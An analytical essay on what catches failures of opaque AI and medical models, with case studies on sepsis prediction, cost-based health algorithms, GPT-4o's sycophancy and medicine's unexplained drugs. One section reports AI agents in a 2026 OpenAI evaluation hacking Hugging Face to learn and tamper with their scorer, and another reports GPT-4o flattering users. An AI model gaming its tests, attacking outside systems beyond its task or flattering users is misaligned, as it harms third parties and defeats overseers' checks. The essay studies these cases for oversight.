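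Monitoring Google Flu Trends against the CDC's weekly figures would have caught the later errors soonest. *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) describes the large errors as mostly avoidable. In a test period, Google's estimates had a mean absolute error of 0.49, compared with 0.31 for a simple projection from earlier CDC reports and 0.23 for a combination of the two. The combination's lower error shows that the searches did contain useful information.

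Google's engineers could read the whole formula behind Google Flu Trends, so it was not opaque in the way a neural network is. But they lacked an explanation of why people search for flu and what might change that.

### Three models trained towards the wrong target

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. More than half of American hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that recalculates every patient's risk of sepsis at short intervals, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

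In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. It missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67 per cent, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Of the 6,971 patients it flagged, 843 had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case. Only 183 of those 843 had not received antibiotics in time, so there was about one useful alert for every 38 patients flagged.

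Karandeep Singh, a co-author, explains the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated their onset to the moment a doctor intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to detect the cases doctors had recognised, at about the time they recognised them. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition, which he considers less useful to hospitals and patients.

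A later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital tested this explanation by changing which predictions counted. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports the results:

| Predictions counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

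The last figure is barely better than chance. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from signs in the data that doctors were already suspicious, just as X-ray models picked up hospital markers.

Anyone who knew that the inputs included antibiotic orders might have suspected this. Epic knew, but it sold the model to hospitals as a proprietary product. A rule favouring readable models would not have removed this commercial secrecy, because the first version was already a logistic regression, one of the most readable kinds of model.

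Other hospitals got very different results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with more than 900,000 patients and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites values from 0.47 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

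In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and is harder to interpret than the first. It also addressed the known faults and let each hospital tune the model on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90.

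The less readable model was the better one here. Epic changed several things at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of each, but a better target and local tuning probably mattered more than readability. To catch 60 per cent of cases with the new version, Michigan would have to raise an alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many patients or get too many alerts. Between 74 and 87 per cent of the patients flagged at these thresholds did not have sepsis. The study excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, a group that made up 30 per cent of Michigan's cases. It also did not measure whether the model saved lives.

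Health care organisations kept using the first version after its faults were diagnosed. In August 2025, more than four years after the Michigan study, over 100 still ran it.

American health systems used a second model with the wrong target to help pick patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because Black patients had less access to care, health systems spent less on them, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

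An accuracy test would have missed this. To use invented figures, suppose a health system spends $1,000 a year on each chronic condition of a White patient and $750 on each condition of a Black patient, and the algorithm predicts these costs perfectly. If the programme admits everyone whose predicted cost is at least $6,000, White patients qualify with six conditions, while Black patients need eight. The model would also pass external validation at a second hospital if that hospital had the same inequality and the testers again scored the predictions against cost.

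Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They found the problem by comparing the scores with patients' illnesses, which required health data but no access to the algorithm's internals. People already knew that access to care was unequal, and whoever chose cost as the target could have predicted the disparity from that fact alone. This makes it the clearest case here for causal knowledge.

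The third case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main language model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day.

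OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail the tests that the update had passed. The update scored well on prepared test questions, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns.

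OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together made the model more flattering. One was a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so the new signal may have weakened the existing signal that had kept flattery in check. This resembles Zittrain's worry about parts that behave well separately but badly together, except that OpenAI had tested the combination and measured the wrong things. The explanation is tentative, and OpenAI does not report retraining the model without the ratings to see whether the flattery disappeared.

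OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. A dedicated test would probably have caught the problem before release, and the staff could have written one without understanding the network.

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* suggests that convenient and seemingly effective stand-ins for the truth may be an important source of bias in many fields. Deployed systems have used doctors' interventions as a stand-in for sepsis, cost for illness, and approval for usefulness. In each case the developer knew what the stand-in was, but how it differed from what people cared about came as a surprise.

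### Agents that attacked a company during a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of AI agents, language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. Some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model involved was an internal prototype rather than a deployed product, and OpenAI did not intend to release it.

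Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated why the agents had joined the attack by reading the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. The most common reason was to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Other reasons were to find solutions to particular tasks and to obtain shared infrastructure or credentials. Some agents mistakenly reasoned that the scorer would fail them if they had obviously cheated.

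This differs from the first public explanation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the agents as simply trying to steal solutions. A company that believed that explanation might have guarded the answers more closely and left the scorer unprotected.

The new account also has weaknesses. METR (2026) calls its answers preliminary and says that the volume of text forced it to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Written reasoning is also only one kind of evidence about why a model acts. It doesn't show the computation that produced it, or why training led to a model that reasoned this way. METR is best known for testing, but it has asked companies to explain such incidents by investigating both the "motives" behind them and how training gave rise to them.

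The question about earlier evidence of accuracy hardly applies, because a hacking score measures what agents can do, not what they will refrain from doing. Cheating on tests was already a familiar pattern. The Decoder mentions similar incidents at Anthropic, another AI developer, and dozens more that METR had documented across the major companies. But there appears to be no record of anyone making the much more specific forecast that agents would attack an outside company to find out about a scorer.

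Monitoring probably offered the earliest warning. The activities leading up to the Hugging Face breach began in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI has since monitored its agents' written reasoning, tool use and actions more closely.

### Two successes without a full explanation

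Learned weather models have entered routine use although nobody can fully explain how they compute a forecast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run one alongside its physical model since February 2025. Such models did very well on recent cyclones but underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind (see the previous section). Forecasters are well placed to manage these limitations because they can check the models often. A centre that issues a forecast every six hours can compare its model with what happened about 1,460 times a year, usually within days, and it has a second model that works on different principles.

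Breast cancer screening gives much slower feedback, since a missed tumour may not be found until a year or two later. The Swedish MASAI trial dealt with this by randomly assigning more than 100,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with the help of an AI system. The system gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

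Radiologists with the system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did about 44 per cent fewer readings. Some tumours would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers is not enough to show a benefit. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. The results of January 2026 showed 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. This met the trial's aim of showing that the AI-supported method was no worse, but the difference is too small to be confident that it was better.

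This is close to the kind of trial London asked for, and nobody had to explain the network first. But the evidence applies only to one system in one Swedish screening programme, where radiologists made the final decisions.

### What would have caught each problem

The last column of this table is a judgement, because nobody can rerun these cases with a different safeguard.

| Case | Evidence beforehand | What went wrong | Cause named in advance? | What would have caught it soonest |
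|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | Correlation of 0.97 on held-out weeks | Missed a pandemic wave, later overestimated flu | Partly: panic searches, but not the missed wave | Monitoring against CDC reports |
| Epic sepsis model, first version | AUC of 0.76–0.83, reported by Epic | AUC of 0.63 at Michigan; 67% of cases missed | The weakness of billing codes was known | External validation that counted only early predictions |
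| Health-needs algorithm | Cost seemed an effective stand-in for need | Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score | Unequal access was known; no known warning about this algorithm | Causal knowledge of what drives cost |
| GPT-4o update | Good test scores and a favourable user trial | Flattery and endorsement of harmful impulses | Yes, within OpenAI | A dedicated test; monitoring caught it within days |
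| OpenAI's agents | Little that bore on restraint | Attack on an outside company | The general pattern, apparently not this form | Monitoring of reasoning and actions |
| Learned weather models | High scores on past weather | Records underestimated | Yes | Monitoring and comparison with physical models |
| MASAI | Earlier studies on stored mammograms | No loss of screening quality found | Does not apply | The randomised trial itself, had there been a loss |

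No row of the table lists inspection of a network's internal computation first. This is weak evidence against inspection, because two of the failed models were simple formulas and nobody has published an attempt to find GPT-4o's sycophancy by examining its internals before release. The table is stronger evidence against the claim that unexplained models fail in ways nobody can foresee. In every failure, someone had at least part of the relevant knowledge, though often not the people who decided whether to deploy the model.

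Causal knowledge and testing also depended on each other. The Michigan researchers could design a revealing test because they understood how a doctor's suspicion shows up in the records. Without that understanding, they might have scored the model over the whole hospital stay and reported an AUC of 0.87.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

Five failures and two successes do not mean that five systems in seven fail. The number of published failures is roughly

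N × p × d,

where N is the number of systems in use, p the chance that one fails and d the chance that somebody notices the failure and publishes it. Five published cases could come from any of these situations:

| Systems in use (N) | Chance of failure (p) | Chance of publication (d) | Expected published cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 100% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 5 |

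The chance of publication also varies between systems. Researchers studied Epic's model because hundreds of hospitals used it, and a similar program in three clinics might have failed unnoticed. Users noticed the sycophantic update within days, but a patient whom the health-needs algorithm passed over would have had no way to know. Successes are selected too, because people rarely fund a trial of 100,000 women unless they already expect the system to work.

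Recalls of medical devices come closer to a systematic count. A study in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025 covered 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3 per cent) in a total of 182 recalls, and about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Recalls were concentrated among devices without reported clinical validation, as one would expect from London's argument, although these devices may also differ from the others in other ways.

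This count does not give a failure rate for opaque models. Some devices had been on sale for years and others for months, so the share recalled will grow. A recall can concern ordinary software or hardware rather than the learned model. The count also omits wrong outputs that nobody notices and health software that never needed authorisation as a device. Above all, it does not separate opaque devices from those whose mechanisms people understand. If opaque devices had five times as many recalls but were ten times as common, they would have the lower recall rate.

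If companies logged incidents systematically, as METR proposes, the count of incidents would improve. Calculating an incident rate would also require a measure of use, such as hours or number of tasks, recorded in the same way for systems with and without explained mechanisms.

### How hindsight makes causes look foreseeable

Hindsight distorts answers to the third question in the table, whether anyone had named the cause, more than answers to the others. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. People he told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than people he hadn't told, even when he asked them to answer as if they hadn't known.

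People who search old documents after a failure make a similar mistake. Ginsberg and colleagues mentioned panic, drug recalls and the absence of demographic data. A reader who knows about the winter of 2012–13 picks out the sentence about panic and forgets the others. If a critic lists 50 ways a system might fail and one of them happens, the list included the failure but gave no way to tell which of the 50 to prepare for. A developer can also make the opposite mistake, calling a failure unforeseeable when a colleague had described it in an internal document that nobody outside has seen.

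To judge foresight fairly, we have to count the warnings that came to nothing as well as those that came true. OpenAI's testers, for example, voiced their unease before the release. The company concluded that it should have listened, and has promised to give such impressions more weight. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o by then, but did not say in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about the ones that turned out well.

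## What medicine's experience with unexplained treatments shows

Zittrain and London both draw on the history of medicine. Zittrain argues that people keep using things that work and leaving the explanation for later, while London argues that a good trial can be more useful than a theory. Medicine is a reasonable test of both views because doctors have used unexplained treatments for more than a century and have often recorded the results.

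### Drugs that worked before anyone could explain them

A chemist at the German company Bayer made pure aspirin in 1897, and the company began selling it two years later. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever. Researchers worked out in the 1990s how the drug blocks the enzyme that makes them. Vane's discovery helped researchers explain how aspirin affects blood clotting and find the low doses that many heart patients now take. But his discovery didn't reveal every danger. Around 1980, epidemiologists who compared sick children with healthy ones linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness that follows viral infections.

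The use of lithium to treat mania came from a mistaken theory. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that a poison in patients' urine caused mania, and while testing this idea he injected guinea pigs with lithium salts, which made them calm. In 1949 he reported that lithium had helped ten manic patients. Nobody has established how it steadies mood. It is poisonous at doses not far above the effective ones, but doctors can control this risk by measuring lithium levels in the blood, without knowing how the drug works.

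The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved modafinil in 1998. Its package insert lists the mechanism as unknown, although researchers know that it binds to a protein that clears the chemical messenger dopamine from the gaps between brain cells. "Unknown" can therefore mean that nobody knows how a drug works, or only that nobody knows which of its effects makes it work.

This vagueness affects every estimate of how common unexplained drugs are. Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, cite estimates that 7 per cent of approved drugs have no known primary target (the molecule in the body that a drug acts on) and up to 18 per cent lack a well-defined mechanism. *Network Analysis of Drug–target Interactions* reports no known target for 61 of 361 new drugs (17 per cent) that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2015.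 In *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA between 2013 and 2023*, Lau and Seifert (2025) classed the mechanism as unclear for 49 of 583 new drugs approved by the FDA (8 per cent) and 12 of 424 approved by the European Medicines Agency (3 per cent).

Drugs with unclear mechanisms made up a larger share of the FDA's approvals than of those under Europe's central procedure. Lau and Seifert suggest that the FDA is more willing to accept partly understood treatments. However, much of the gap comes from drugs that the European procedure did not approve, in some cases because no company had applied. Of the FDA's 49 drugs with unclear mechanisms, 32 were among the 185 that only the FDA approved. Among its other 398 drugs, 4 per cent had unclear mechanisms, close to the European figure.

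By any of these counts, unexplained drugs are a minority. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* notes that the FDA doesn't require a known mechanism. Even so, companies usually know at least a drug's target. A target is only part of an explanation, since someone can know which protein a drug blocks without knowing why blocking it relieves depression.

Companies have also found good drugs by searching without a target. Swinney, who studies how companies discover medicines, counted 50 small-molecule drugs with new mechanisms approved from 1999 to 2008. Companies found 28 of them by testing substances for a useful effect on cells or animals, and 17 by starting from a chosen target. But Jörg Eder and colleagues (2014), who included antibodies and other biological drugs in a later count, attributed 78 of 113 drugs to the target-based approach. Which approach comes out ahead seems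 to depend on which drugs researchers count and how they classify them.

### Convincing mechanisms that failed in trials

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and in the 1980s doctors knew that patients with more of these beats were more likely to die suddenly. Doctors also had drugs that suppressed the beats, and many prescribed them because they inferred that the drugs would save lives.

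The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs would prevent deaths. Researchers first gave each patient a drug to check that it suppressed the extra beats, then randomly assigned those it worked for to stay on the drug or take a placebo. In the encainide and flecainide part of the trial, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died within about ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, or roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated.

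The doctors were right about the first step of the mechanism, and the researchers had confirmed it in every patient. A simple formula shows what was missing:

change in risk of death = a·b + c.

Here a is the drug's effect on the number of extra beats, b is the effect of each extra beat on the risk of death, and c is the drug's effect on that risk by every other route. Doctors had measured a. They had inferred b from the observation that patients with more extra beats died more often, rather than from an intervention. They had mostly neglected c, and the drugs caused dangerous rhythms in damaged hearts. A trial that counts deaths measures the whole sum, even if nobody knows the separate terms.

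People who ate more beta-carotene, a substance in carrots and other vegetables, developed less lung cancer, and laboratory work suggested that it could protect cells from damage. The Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial (CARET) randomly assigned 18,314 smokers, former smokers and asbestos workers to take either a placebo or beta-carotene with a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial 21 months early, in January 1996. Lung cancer was 28 per cent more common in the group taking the supplements, and deaths from all causes were 17 per cent more common. A Finnish trial of 29,133 male smokers had already found 18 per cent more lung cancer among those taking beta-carotene.

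Radical mastectomy remained in use much longer. From the 1890s, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. They believed that the disease spread outward in an orderly way, so a larger operation should catch more of it. In 1971 an American trial called B-04 began to compare this operation with less extensive ones in 1,665 women. Among women whose nodes seemed healthy on examination, some had the radical operation and some had only the breast removed. After 25 years, the death rate among those who had only the breast removed was 3 per cent higher than after radical mastectomy, with a margin of error from 13 per cent lower to 23 per cent higher. About 40 per cent of those who had the radical operation turned out to have cancer in the removed nodes. A similar share of those who had only the breast removed must have kept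 cancerous nodes, yet this made no detectable difference to survival.

One theory of how breast cancer spreads had sustained the larger operation for decades, and a rival theory helped bring about this trial. Bernard Fisher, the surgeon who led the trial, had concluded from laboratory research that breast cancer cells can spread through the blood early on, in which case a larger operation would come too late for many women.

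These three cases are famous because they went badly, so they cannot show how often plausible mechanisms fail. Drug development as a whole is a better guide. Only about 10 per cent of the programmes that reach human trials end in approval, although most begin with an idea about how the drug will work. Some fail because of side effects or lack of money rather than because the idea was false. Even so, a company that has only a plausible mechanism should expect its drug to fail.

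### Genetic evidence about drug targets

Some causal evidence is much better than a plausible story, and genetics offers a way to measure how much such evidence helps. People inherit their genes largely by chance and before they fall ill. If people with a less active version of a gene have less heart disease, diet or the disease itself is unlikely to fully explain the difference. A drug that blocks that gene's protein might therefore have a similar effect.

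Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, took 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease from a commercial database of drug development. They matched these with 81,939 links between genes and traits. A pair counted as genetically supported if the target's gene had a link to the same disease or a very similar one, which was true of 7.3 per cent of pairs. They then calculated the relative success

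RS = (X₁/N₁) / (X₀/N₀),

where N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of pairs with and without genetic support that started a stage, and X₁ and X₀ are the numbers that advanced. From the first human trials to approval, the ratio was 2.6.

The advantage was largest in phases II and III, which test whether a drug works, and small in phase I, which mainly tests safety, as one would expect if genetic evidence helps people choose targets that affect the disease. The ratio rose to 3.7 for the strongest kind of evidence, which comes from diseases caused by a single gene. It was above 2 in 11 of the 17 areas of medicine the researchers examined.

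Most drugs with genetic support still fail. If 9 per cent of programmes without that support succeed, a ratio of 2.6 gives about 23 per cent for those with it. A genetic link is an even weaker reason to choose a gene as a drug target. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues found that approved drugs targeted 4 of 19 genes behind single-gene forms of diabetes, but 2 of 645 genes that recent large surveys had newly linked to the disease.

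The ratio is harder to interpret because the analysis is retrospective. Researchers found most of the genetic support after companies had chosen the targets, so few of these programmes show what happens when a company acts on genetic evidence. Scientists may also be more likely to study a gene after a drug that targets it succeeds, as *Human genetics as a model for target validation* points out. One reply is that the ratio was similar, at 1.8, in an earlier analysis limited to genome-wide surveys, which scan all of people's DNA instead of starting with a gene chosen in advance.

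King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, also tested whether genetic evidence predicted later successes, and found that it did for single-gene diseases. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* still calls the prospective benefit of genetic evidence unclear. Few programmes can settle the question yet, because those that started from genetics took an average of 13 years to get from the genetic discovery to a first trial.

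The pooled ratio may also partly reflect differences between fields, because areas of medicine with more genetic support had higher success rates overall. But the ratio was above 1 in nearly every field. Minikel and colleagues also looked at drugs that companies had tried against several diseases. After allowing for how far each drug got in any disease, the odds of advancing further were 82 per cent higher for diseases with genetic support. Differences between fields or in the quality of companies can't easily explain that result.

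The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, rebuilt the analysis and got ratios of about 2.6 to 2.7 with the original trial data, 2.9 with a single carefully maintained public source, and only 1.5 with a pool of public registries. Part of the drop is arithmetic, because 36 per cent of pairs in the pooled data counted as successes, compared with 14 per cent in the narrower data, and if a third of pairs succeed anyway, no group can do more than about three times as well. In the pooled data, evidence from a database rich in single-gene diseases also went from the strongest predictor to the weakest (4.4 to 1.2), which counts against treating the original ranking as proof that surer causes bring more success.

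This is evidence for the value of causal knowledge, though not quite of explanation. A genetic link suggests that changing the target changes the disease, but it often reveals little about the steps in between. The analysis even left out whether a variant made its gene more or less active. Companies seem to have benefited from knowing roughly where to intervene, without a complete account of the mechanism.

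### AstraZeneca before and after it changed its rules

At the drug company AstraZeneca, people deliberately asked for better causal evidence. In *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014), company scientists reviewed its small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010. Too many drugs had passed phase I and then failed in phase II.

*At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Krol, 2014) reports the review's finding that in 40 per cent of the projects that closed because the drug didn't work, the team lacked clear data linking the target to the disease or a well-validated animal model. Where the target had a known genetic link to the disease, only 27 per cent of phase II projects had failed by the time of the review, compared with 57 per cent of the others. Managers had judged teams by how many compounds they had in testing, which rewarded them for pushing weak candidates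 forward. One project had seven back-up molecules, which all failed because of the same toxic effect.

The teams rated their own confidence in the targets. If they did so after a project had failed, hindsight may have lowered their ratings. A genetic link is harder to reinterpret in hindsight, so the comparison of 27 with 57 per cent is probably the better evidence.

AstraZeneca then adopted five criteria for its projects, starting with "the right target", and asked teams to explain how a drug should affect the disease. The share of candidate drugs that got through phase III rose from 4 per cent in 2005–2010 to 19 per cent in 2012–2016.

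A company can raise its success rate without producing more drugs. If 4 out of 100 candidates would succeed in trials, dropping 79 of the failures beforehand leaves 4 successes out of 21, or 19 per cent. That would still save money and spare patients from pointless trials. It also takes some skill, because dropping candidates at random would leave the rate at about 4 per cent. But a company can also raise its rate by choosing easier projects. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) notes that the later data covered well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug. Where other companies' trials had already shown that a target worked, AstraZeneca could benefit from causal knowledge it hadn't produced.

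The target rule was also only one of many changes. *Six decades of evidence* notes that the company improved its choice of patients, its safety tests and its modelling of doses over the same period. *The endless frontier?*, which uses data on more than 50,000 projects from 1990 to 2017, reports that failure rates had also recently fallen across the industry at every stage of human trials. Better evidence on targets may therefore have helped a great deal, but the before-and-after figures cannot show how much. A fairer test would have applied the new rule to a random half of the company's projects.

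### The Russo-Williamson thesis

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires both evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence of a mechanism connecting the two.

This is because each kind of evidence covers a weakness in the other. Two things can be correlated because of a hidden third factor, as class attendance and exam results were in the earlier school example, and evidence of a mechanism linking them makes that less likely. Even when a mechanism is real, other processes can cancel or reverse its effect, as in CAST, and only evidence about the overall difference in outcomes can rule that out.

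A deliberately absurd trial shows why a statistically significant result may not be enough to establish that a treatment works. In 2001 the physician Leonard Leibovici published a study of 3,393 patients who had had bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996. In July 2000 he randomly divided them into two groups, and someone said a prayer for one group. The patients in that group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays, years before the prayer. The differences were statistically significant, but few readers concluded that prayer works backward in time, because they knew of no mechanism by which it could and had good reason to attribute the results to chance.

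Critics reply that doctors have rightly accepted many causal claims without a known mechanism. For example, they could establish that aspirin relieves pain without knowing about prostaglandins. Defenders answer that the thesis asks only for evidence that some mechanism exists, not for its details. People swallow aspirin, it enters the blood, and the pain fades soon afterwards, which makes a biological connection very credible. This answer meets the objection but weakens the thesis, because if such general knowledge is enough, the thesis no longer requires regulators to reject a drug like modafinil.

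A related objection is that a large, well-run randomised trial can satisfy both requirements by itself. If chance and bias are unlikely explanations, something about the treatment must have caused the difference. The philosopher Phyllis Illari distinguishes what evidence is about from how researchers obtain it, so evidence of a mechanism can come from a trial as well as from a laboratory. On this reading, London could accept the thesis and still rely mainly on trials.

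Demanding a mechanism can also lead to deaths. At a Vienna maternity clinic, 18 per cent of mothers died in April 1847. After the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis made staff wash their hands in a chlorine solution, the figure fell to about 2 per cent that summer. Many doctors rejected his conclusion, partly because it didn't fit their theories of disease. The thesis can be too lenient as well, since beta-carotene had both kinds of evidence before the CARET trial and was still harmful. The thesis specifies which types of evidence people need but not how strong each must be.

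In AI, the thesis applies to claims about the effects of using a model, such as "using this system improves screening". A forecast that a patient has a tumour is not in itself a causal claim. The Swedish mammography trial supplied evidence of the difference the system made to screening. The mechanism was that radiologists looked harder at the women and areas the system marked. A hospital with only a held-out accuracy score lacks evidence of what difference using the system makes, and an explanation of the network's computation would not supply it.

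### Where drugs and models differ

A drug is a fixed molecule, so evidence about it can accumulate for a long time. Aspirin, for example, is chemically the same today as it was in 1899. Retraining a model produces a new function, even if the model keeps its old name. Suppose a hospital's model makes a certain serious mistake in one of every 10,000 patients. The hospital would need to use the model on about 30,000 patients to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the mistake even once. At 40 patients a day that takes two years, and after each update the earlier cases are weaker evidence about how the model behaves. A chatbot with millions of users reaches 30,000 uses almost at once, so the difficulty there is noticing the mistake.

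However, a drug's effect can change even when its molecule stays the same. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, for example, which is a kind of distribution shift. Doctors discovered this resistance largely by continuing to test, and understanding how it arises then helped them slow it.

Doctors may prescribe a drug for uses that regulators haven't approved. David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of American prescriptions for common drugs were for such uses. A drug acts on the human body whatever it is prescribed for, so much of what doctors learn about its side effects in one disease applies to others. Evidence about a general language model in one use applies less well to other uses. For example, its record in summarising medical notes is weak evidence of whether it will give sound legal advice.

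For decades, drug makers have also had to report serious side effects to regulators, and doctors and patients can report them too. Many cases still go unreported, but the reports have led to warnings and drug withdrawals. Comparable duties for AI developers are recent and apply only to some systems. In these respects, the comparison with drugs makes opaque models look better than they should, because people who accept an unexplained drug rely on protections that many models lack.

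In other ways, models are easier to test and correct than drugs. An engineer can test a model on two versions of the same record a million times without harming anyone, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient a drug and a placebo at the same moment. A developer can also withdraw a bad update within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Engineers can inspect a model far more completely than pharmacologists can inspect a patient. Vane used tissue from guinea pigs' lungs to work out what aspirin does in people, whereas an engineer can experiment on the very model that a hospital uses. That might make a model easier to explain than a drug. Medicine's record can't show whether the explanation would be as useful. The evidence from genetics and from AstraZeneca concerns causes in the body, so it supports research into what causes sepsis or pneumonia more directly than research into the networks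 that predict them.

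## Tests of whether causal models hold up better under change

Drug companies seem to have made better choices when they knew roughly what causes a disease. Many machine learning researchers have hoped that causal knowledge would also keep forecasts accurate when conditions change, but the results of tests on real data have been mostly disappointing. The case for causal methods is stronger when someone has to choose an action, although tests of that use have also given mixed results.

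### Why causes should predict more stably

Suppose smoke in the air makes people cough, and people with bad coughs take sick days. Both smoke and sick days then predict how badly someone coughs. If employers start offering paid sick leave, people will take more days off for the same cough, and a forecast based on sick days will overestimate how badly they cough. Smoke will still affect lungs the same way, so a forecast based on smoke will be as accurate as before.

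Write PA(Y) for the direct causes of an outcome Y. If a shift leaves the process that produces Y intact, then

P_old(Y | PA(Y)) = P_new(Y | PA(Y)).

The same stability is not guaranteed when Y is predicted from its effects, or from variables that merely share a cause with it. But an equation that predicts Y from its causes may be stable and still predict poorly. If smoke explains little of the coughing in one town, for example, it may explain just as little in the next.

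Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, treat a picture as a mixture of core factors, which determine its label, and other factors, such as the background. They prove that a model will predict optimally in a new setting if it responds only to the core factors and fits its training data as well as possible, and if that data included all the core factors found in the new setting. The weather models trained without any strong tropical cyclones failed the last condition, so the theorem wouldn't have guaranteed optimal predictions even if they had responded only to core factors.

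### Finding causes by looking for what stays the same

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) presents a method that uses this stability to discover causes. The method, invariant causal prediction, needs groups of records collected under at least two different conditions, called environments. It tests every set of predictors, rejects those whose relation to the outcome differs between environments, and identifies as causes only the variables that appear in every remaining set.

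Take two towns, and let S be smoke, Y the severity of a person's cough and W sick days, each measured as a difference from the average. In both towns

Y = S + U,

where U is chance variation with a variance of 1. In the first town S has a variance of 1 and W = Y + V, where V is more chance variation with a variance of 1. In the second town S has a variance of 3, and employers pay sick leave, so W = 2Y + V. A researcher who has the records but doesn't know these equations fits the best linear formula for Y in each town.

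| Predictors | Town 1: formula | Town 1: error variance | Town 2: formula | Town 2: error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Smoke | S | 1.00 | S | 1.00 |
| Sick days | 0.67W | 0.67 | 0.47W | 0.24 |
| Both | 0.5S + 0.5W | 0.50 | 0.2S + 0.4W | 0.20 |

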